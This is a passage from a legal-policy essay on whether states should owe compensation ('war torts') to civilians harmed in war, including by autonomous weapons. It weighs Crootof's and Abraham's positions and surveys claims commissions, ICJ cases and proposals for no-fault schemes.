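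He also objects that Crootof applies peacetime rules to war without adapting them. In peacetime, people may not injure one another without consent or authority, so a court can presume fault when someone's very dangerous activity hurts a stranger. In war, he writes, combatants may injure others, and injuring them is in some ways the purpose of war. Under the laws of war, only some of these injuries are wrongs. If states also had to pay for the others, the same deaths would be both permissible collateral damage and wrongful losses that require reparation.

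In his 2019 article, Abraham treats any loss that a state inflicts on a civilian in combat as presumptively a wrong, but one the state can justify by showing that it complied with the laws of war. His book, *Tort Liability in Warfare* (Abraham, 2024), develops a general account on which civilians keep their private rights in war and ordinary domestic tort law could apply when states wrongfully violate them. The families of the five bystanders at the depot would have no such tort claim.

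### Can a justified act create a debt?

Abraham's charge of contradiction depends on the premise that a duty to pay implies a wrong. Ronen's quasi-strict liability would carry no such implication, and Bazargan-Forward (2026) gives an argument for separating the two in *Compensation and Necessity in War*. He imagines a woman who can save her life only by throwing a bomb at a murderous attacker. The blast kills the attacker and breaks a bystander's arm. The woman was justified in throwing the bomb, but the bystander had done nothing to lose the right not to be injured. Because she escaped harm by shifting some of it onto the bystander, fairness requires compensation. The attacker should pay, but since he is dead, the duty falls at least partly on her. Philosophers who think that a right never covers justified harm would reject the premise that the bystander had a right against this injury.

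Abraham comes close to accepting it himself. He sees nothing in the nature of war that would exclude the tort rule on private necessity. The Minnesota Supreme Court explained in 1910 that, under this rule, a starving man may take what he needs to live without moral guilt but must pay for it when he can. Abraham fits the rule into his theory by saying the law imputes fault to the person who causes the loss. He suggests that in war the rule might protect only a state's own people, because otherwise states might have to compensate even enemy combatants. Crootof's proposal avoids that result by covering only civilians.

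States have sometimes paid without admitting a breach. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, President Reagan insisted that the United States had not violated the laws of war but promptly offered compensation to the victims' families. According to Reisman, the United States later paid. The offer was voluntary, so it shows that such payments are possible but does not establish a duty to make them.

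Bazargan-Forward's argument also supports a narrower duty than Crootof's, because it concerns force used in self-defence and requires the aggressor to pay first. Taken literally, the 2022 definition would make a country resisting an invasion pay for every civilian it lawfully injured, even when the invader had placed its guns among them. Reisman's 1997 proposal avoided this by dividing the cost according to how much each side had contributed to the injury, so a side that used civilians as human shields might owe most of it. A treaty on war torts would need a similar rule, or states with a strong claim to be defending themselves would have good reason to reject it.

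Crootof also offers a more practical reply to the objection. She suggests running two systems side by side, one in which claimants must prove that a state was at fault and another in which administrators pay without asking about fault. Abraham approves of this suggestion. Workers' compensation schemes already pay for losses that involve no wrong, and he accepts that there may be good policy reasons for similar payments in war, as long as they have their own justification and are not presented as correcting a wrong.

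A no-fault scheme would also answer a complaint by the lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard, which Abraham describes in his 2019 article. She imagines two neighbours whose houses are in ruins, one because an attacker deliberately targeted it and the other because it stood too close to a lawful target. Their losses are the same, but existing law requires compensation only for the first house.

With two systems, Crootof and Abraham disagree much less, because the bystanders' families would receive money on either view. The remaining dispute is mostly about who pays. If many states contribute to a common fund, the army that bombed the depot has no particular reason to be more careful next time. If the administrators charge each state for the harm it causes, the army does have a reason, but the scheme is then hard to distinguish from strict liability.

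### Would states fight differently?

One of Crootof's main arguments for war torts is that they would give states a reason to reduce civilian harm. According to Abraham, though, she doubts they would do this directly and thinks an indirect effect is more likely. She also expects war torts to produce better information about civilian harm, which would be useful if Hathaway and Khan are right that the American military did little to learn from its errors.

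Israel offers some evidence on the direct effect. A 1952 law allows people to sue the state but exempts it from liability for combat, and Israeli courts have interpreted the exemption in more than 290 cases. Abraham (2022), in *Tort Liability, Combatant Activities, and the Question of Over-Deterrence*, surveyed 320 combatants, interviewed 13 politicians, senior officers and government lawyers, and studied the history of the exemption up to 2021. He was testing a common argument for such exemptions, that liability would make soldiers too cautious to fight, and his findings suggested that liability deterred them too little.

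Abraham argues that liability deters people who can choose what to do, know the likely costs and expect to bear them. Soldiers mostly follow orders. Politicians have more freedom, but they may prefer the consequences of fighting to the political consequences of doing nothing. Nobody has reliable information during a war, and the state pays any damages, which barely affect its budget.

The lawsuits led officials to see Palestinians' claims as a way of continuing the war in court, and led the legislature to widen the state's immunity. That is a bad sign for Crootof's proposal because it suggests that a state that doesn't want to pay may change the law instead of its conduct. A treaty would offer some protection because no party could rewrite it alone, but a state could still refuse to join.

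Abraham calls the study exploratory and does not claim to have proved cause and effect. He also examined mainly whether liability discourages people from fighting, whereas Crootof wants them to fight with more care. With autonomous weapons, officials must take much of that care long before a battle, when they choose a system, test it and set the limits within which it may attack. They have time and information that soldiers under fire lack, so liability might influence them more. But they would bear the cost only if the damages came out of their own department's budget.

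In the earlier numerical example, $25,000 of expected civilian harm remained after the state took the precaution. If that harm is lawful, the state owes nothing for it under the 2016 definition and runs the mission. Under the 2022 definition with strict liability, it owes the full sum and gives up the mission. This difference depends on a realistic price for the harm. Reisman reports that American condolence payments, which express sympathy to victims of combat, were capped at $2,500 for a life in Iraq. At that price, ten expected deaths would add only $25,000 to the cost of an operation.

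If states owed the same amount for five lawful deaths as for five unlawful ones, even generous compensation would give them no extra reason to obey the laws of war. Reisman's separate penalty for violations would give them one, and a war torts treaty could include a similar penalty.

### Whether payment becomes a licence

Some critics fear that compensation would make killing easier, because officials might accept more civilian deaths if they could pay the families afterwards. Reisman himself acknowledges the danger of a "pay-to-kill exchange".

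Bazargan-Forward replies that a duty to compensate would add a restriction on states and would not permit any attack that is now forbidden. He argues that a state that could compensate the bystanders it injures but refuses has caused more harm than it needed to, which makes the attack itself unjust. Full payment also does not make the injury acceptable in advance, because the victim never had the chance to refuse the bargain. He predicts that states would become more careful, since the officials who manage their budgets would dislike the expense.

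That prediction is hard to reconcile with Abraham's findings on deterrence. If damages barely affect the budget, they will do little to restrain officials. But even a small payment might ease consciences and make a doubtful strike feel acceptable, which is the more serious form of the worry. No one in this debate has measured that effect.

Payment can also look like a purchase to the people who receive it. Bazargan-Forward cites a Pakistani father who, after his son died in a drone attack, told an interviewer that he did not want to sell his son. The United States officially describes its condolence payments as gestures of sympathy, not admissions of moral or legal responsibility. A war tort award would at least acknowledge that the state had caused the death and owed the family compensation.

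## Who would claim, who would decide, and whether states would agree

No existing court or commission could make such an award. A civilian injured by a foreign army usually depends on their own government to bring a claim, or on the government that injured them to offer money.

### What victims receive now

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988, Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The court can hear a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States argued that it had not. The court never ruled on that objection because the two governments settled in 1996. According to Crootof, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It never admitted fault or publicly punished anyone in the navy.

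The families did not have to prove what the crew or the Aegis system had done wrong, which is much of what Crootof wants from a war tort. But the settlement took almost eight years and required Iran to sue and the United States to negotiate, and no judge ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo got further with its case against Uganda, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2005 the court held Uganda responsible for violations during its military intervention in the Congo, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment. Abraham explains that the court relaxed the usual rules of proof, so the Congo did not have to establish every individual loss. For injuries in territory that Uganda had occupied, the Congo had to prove only that they had happened, and Uganda then had to show that its own failures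 were not the cause.

The court awarded "global sums" based on its general impression of the evidence and did not explain how it calculated them. Judge Robinson called them "snatched from thin air". Abraham agrees that the method was unclear. He would require proof of the amount for losses with a market value, such as a destroyed house, and keep global sums for losses such as death and pain, which no one can calculate.

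The Congolese victims had no right to bring the case or to collect the money. The court describes individuals as the ultimate beneficiaries of reparations, but the award belongs to their government.

Criminal courts rarely fill this gap. Crootof notes in *The Case for War Torts* (2022) that the International Criminal Court had by then ordered reparations in three cases, only one of which, *Al Mahdi*, required individual compensation. The convicted man could not afford it, so a trust fund financed largely by voluntary donations had to help pay, and 740 people had received payments.

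### Where victims could bring a war tort claim

In 2016 Crootof suggested a broad treaty on autonomous weapons, to which states could add more detailed protocols. One protocol, on liability, would at least confirm that the existing rules of state responsibility apply to these weapons. It could also require each member to let people sue over war torts in its own courts, which might mean giving up some of its immunity from suit.

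A more ambitious treaty could create a special tribunal for war torts committed by autonomous weapons. Crootof thinks states might accept such a tribunal more readily than the International Court of Justice, because its narrow jurisdiction would not expose them to other kinds of suit. She also proposes "International Representative Plaintiffs", independent officials who would sue states on behalf of victims, much as prosecutors bring criminal cases. They would help people who are too poor to sue a state and people whose government has political reasons not to. States and individuals could ask the officials to take up a case, but the officials would decide whether to do so and could leave a victim with no case.

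A country could act alone by opening its courts to war tort claims from anywhere in the world. The United States already has the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in federal court over some violations of international law. The Supreme Court has restricted it mainly to claims with a strong connection to American territory. Crootof much prefers an international system, because national courts that judge foreign states tend to cause diplomatic conflict.

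Crootof returned to these choices in *Implementing War Torts* (2023), this time for civilian harm from any weapon, lawful or unlawful. An institution covering all such harm would receive far more claims than a tribunal for unlawful accidents with autonomous weapons. The article compares five options for where to house it.

| Institution | How a victim would be compensated | Example |
|---|---|---|
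| International tribunal | Proves a case against a particular state | International Court of Justice, though only states can sue there |
| Claims commission | Files a claim that officials process under common rules | United Nations Compensation Commission, for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait |
| Victims' fund | Receives money from a pool | The International Criminal Court's trust fund |
| Hybrid | Uses a mixed procedure, or chooses between a quick payment and a lawsuit | The fund for victims of the September 11 attacks |
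| Domestic courts | Sues under national law | Dutch courts |

Crootof has been reluctant to choose a design, because each involves difficult political trade-offs. She most firmly favors a permanent institution with broad jurisdiction over the separate bodies that states now set up after particular wars.

The main trade-off is between speed and accountability. The American Branch of the International Law Association's *Launching an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2023) reports that the United Nations Compensation Commission resolved about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants. A tribunal could not hold a separate trial for each claim. But a family who lost someone on the cruise ship might want to know why the navy's patrol system fired, and a commission that pays standard sums has little reason to find out. Under the hybrid Crootof describes,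 the family could take the quick payment or sue the state for an explanation and an award more specific to their case.

A victims' fund can pay people even when the responsible state refuses to take part. The Atlantic Council's *Syria Victims Fund* proposes that states pool the fines and forfeitures they collect for crimes and sanctions violations linked to Syria. The fund would help people who have little hope of compensation from their own government, but the state that harmed them would pay nothing extra.

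*Implementing War Torts* identifies several matters that the founders of any institution would have to settle, including what harm counts, what standard of liability applies, how a claimant proves causation, what defences a state has and what remedies are available. Strict liability would settle only the standard of liability. If three armies are shelling a city, a family whose home is destroyed would not have to prove carelessness, but they may still be unable to show whose shell hit it. Abraham reports that Crootof expects an insurance-like scheme to reduce such problems of proof. The scheme could pay anyone injured in the fighting, but it could not charge the army responsible without identifying it.

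### Individuals or states as claimants

In her 2022 article, Crootof left open whether injured civilians or their governments would hold the right to claim. In an essay from the same year, she gave reasons not to rely on governments. They often sign away their citizens' claims in peace treaties, and when they do receive reparations, they have no duty to pass them on. A government may also care little about victims from a marginalised group, or spend the money on rebuilding that does not make up for victims' particular losses.

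The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled only on claims brought by the two governments, illustrates the danger. It awarded about $163 million to Eritrea and $174 million to Ethiopia. If the governments had offset the awards, Eritrea would have paid Ethiopia about $11 million, and victims on both sides could have received nothing.

Abraham nevertheless argues that only states should be able to claim under international law. On his theory, a wrongdoer owes repair to the party whose right it violated. The laws of war currently create rights and duties only between states, so when an army breaks them, it wrongs the other state, and that state should bring the claim. He proposes that injured civilians sue under domestic tort law instead. International claims would then cover losses that no individual can sue for, such as wrecked infrastructure or stolen natural resources. The threat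 of such claims would also encourage governments to open their own courts to victims.

This is a good account of what follows from present law, but a war torts treaty would change that law. Crootof points out that human rights and investment treaties already let individuals enforce rights directly against states. Abraham accepts that his conclusion could change if the laws of war gave individuals rights. He also concedes that Crootof's aims would be easier to achieve if civilians could bring claims themselves, because politics would not decide which claims went ahead.

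His alternative depends on domestic courts, whose record is mixed. According to *The Right to Reparation for Victims of Armed Conflict*, victims have run into state immunity, time limits and high standards of evidence, and suits brought in Germany, Japan and the United States by victims of the Second World War had unsatisfactory results. Immunity is an obstacle mainly when victims sue a state in another country's courts. In the responsible state's own courts, the result depends on national law. German courts have held that the laws of war give individuals no right to compensation. But in 2022 a Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to compensate survivors of a 2007 air strike on a housing compound in Chora, Afghanistan, that killed at least eighteen civilians. The court required the state to show that it had attacked a military target, and the state could not.

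The Chora case also shows why individuals need some way to claim for themselves. Dutch troops were in Afghanistan to support its government, which had little reason to sue an ally. If only states could bring war tort claims, many civilians killed in wars of this kind would have no one to represent them.

### Why states might accept liability

As evidence that states might agree, Crootof first points to payments they already make. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007 the United States gave about $32 million to civilians it had injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those it had killed. Under its Foreign Claims Act of 1942, it compensates people abroad for damage caused by its forces, and the officials who apply the act often find ways around its exclusions. A NATO agreement also lets people in a host country seek damages for torts by visiting troops.

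Most of the legal duties among these examples concern accidents outside combat or payments to people in allied countries. The Foreign Claims Act covers losses unrelated to combat, according to *Collateral Damages*. Condolence payments are a separate, voluntary practice and can stop. The American military made none in 2020 or 2022 and only one in 2021, although Congress had authorised money for them. In 2022 the Defense Department adopted a plan to better prevent and respond to civilian harm, but the Trump administration has since given this work lower priority and disbanded the department's centre for protecting civilians.

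A government that makes voluntary payments decides who gets money and how much, and it can often require recipients to give up further claims. It may be reluctant to exchange that control for a legal duty to pay. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Policies and the Creation of Customary International Law Requirements*, a panel discussion, describes how some critics fear that voluntary policies to protect civilians will become legal obligations over time, while others dismiss them as public relations. Customary international law forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A state that calls every payment a gesture of sympathy therefore helps prevent the practice from becoming law.

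Crootof also thinks that states object more to moral blame than to paying. Iran called the destruction of Flight 655 a "criminal act" and a "massacre". The United States rejected those accusations but was willing to pay. She argues that states could accept liability for war torts without seeming to confess to war crimes if a treaty clearly separated the two.

This argument works better for her 2022 definition than for the 2016 one it was meant to support. Under the 2016 definition, a war tort is still a serious violation of international humanitarian law, and President Reagan had denied that any violation took place, so a new name would not have changed what he was being asked to admit. Under the 2022 definition, the United States could have accepted that it owed the families compensation while maintaining that its crew had acted lawfully.

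### The case against expecting consent

Experience in environmental law suggests that states might not agree to war torts. Crootof cites the legal scholar Noah Sachs, who found in 2008 that states had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage but that few had taken effect. She replies that the alternative in environmental law is no liability at all, which states are content with. But she expects the public to demand that someone be punished after a massacre by an autonomous weapon. Without tort liability, she argues, courts would stretch criminal law to convict somebody, as she thinks happened at Nuremberg, so states should prefer to create war torts first.

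The threat of criminal trials is weak against the states that matter most. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court, and their prosecutors are unlikely to charge their own officers with new kinds of crimes. The threat also supports only the 2016 proposal. A proportionate strike that kills five bystanders is lawful, so a government that refuses to pay for the deaths need not fear a criminal trial.

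Many states have also been unwilling to let international judges rule on their conduct. In 2016 only 72 of the 193 members of the United Nations had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. China, France, Russia and the United States, four of the five permanent members of the Security Council, were not among them. Accepting a special tribunal would be a smaller commitment, but the tribunal would still judge how states fight. States would find the 2022 proposal harder to accept than the 2016 one because it covers every weapon and would cost them far more.

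### The claims commission for Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine led Crootof to think states might now be ready for something larger. In November 2022 the United Nations General Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation for the injuries caused by its violations and recommended a register of damage. The Council of Europe has since created the register, and states have been working to establish a commission to decide the claims. Crootof would welcome any compensation for Ukrainians but objects to another institution for a single war, because victims who attract less political sympathy would still have nowhere to bring a claim.

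The availability of money may explain why states keep creating claims commissions one war at a time. The American Branch of the International Law Association observes that commissions are most feasible when money is already available. The United States had frozen about $12 billion in Iranian assets before a tribunal for claims between the two countries began work, and the Security Council paid Kuwait's claimants from Iraqi oil sales. A permanent war torts institution would have no such money and would have to rely on its members to pay.

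Western governments hold roughly $300 billion in frozen Russian assets, but taking the money raises the problem of immunity again. Hathaway, Mills and Poston (2023), in *War Reparations*, report that European officials had rejected one plan to do so as too legally risky, because international law protects a state's property from seizure by other states. They argue instead for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. States could not use countermeasures to collect the compensation for lawful harm in the 2022 proposal unless a treaty first made failure to pay a breach.

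A commission for Ukraine could still compensate some people injured in attacks that complied with the laws of war. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that because the invasion itself was illegal, Russia owes reparation for all the damage it directly causes in combat. Abraham reads the Congo judgment as supporting this only in occupied territory. Even on Haque's view, the duty depends on who started the war, whereas Crootof's 2022 definition would also make Ukraine compensate civilians it lawfully injured while defending itself. There is little sign in the current negotiations that states want such a rule.

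### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been negotiating a possible protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that states extend by adding protocols on particular arms. The draft includes a provision on investigating violations of international humanitarian law and providing redress for them.

That is fairly close to the minimum Crootof proposed in 2016, but it would not cover war torts in the 2022 sense, because the families of bystanders killed by a lawful strike would have no violation to cite. The cruise ship passengers' families might have none either, if the law excuses reasonable mistakes. And unless states agree on an independent body to hear claims, each government would judge claims about its own weapons. The negotiators could choose wider wording. Some agreements on other weapons already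 call for assistance to everyone the weapon injures, whether or not its use was lawful. But the talks proceed by consensus, so any of the states that oppose binding limits could block the text.

### A scheme that needs no treaty

In April 2026 Sarah Donilon, Hathaway and Squires proposed that states compensate any civilian harmed by their military operations, whether or not the harm was lawful. Their model is the U.S. War Hazards Compensation Act (1942), part of a programme that provides a form of workers' compensation for civilian contractors injured or killed in war. The employer or the government pays, regardless of fault.

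The proposal would cover much the same harm as Crootof's 2022 definition. It would compensate both the cruise ship families and the bystanders' families, and no one would have to examine the patrol system's software or decide whether a mistake was reasonable. A legislature could enact it without waiting for other countries. Because it would not require finding a wrong, it would also avoid Abraham's objection that Crootof confuses harms with wrongs.

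The contractors' programme is weaker evidence that a scheme for civilians would win political support. A government that needs people to work in a war zone has a practical reason to insure them, whereas foreign civilians have no vote and nothing to bargain with. But the contractors' programme has lasted more than eighty years, while discretionary payments to foreign civilians nearly stopped within two decades of the invasion of Afghanistan. If Congress created a legal entitlement for civilians, officials could not end it simply by declining to pay.

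A national scheme would still leave the state to decide whether it had caused the harm, and Hathaway and Khan's findings suggest that the American military would miss many victims. Crootof's essay suggests that an international institution could provide outside supervision. It could leave claims to any state that handled them effectively and hear the rest itself, much as the International Criminal Court defers to national prosecutions. States with a working compensation scheme would give up little by joining, but those with no scheme would have the most to pay and the strongest reason to stay out.
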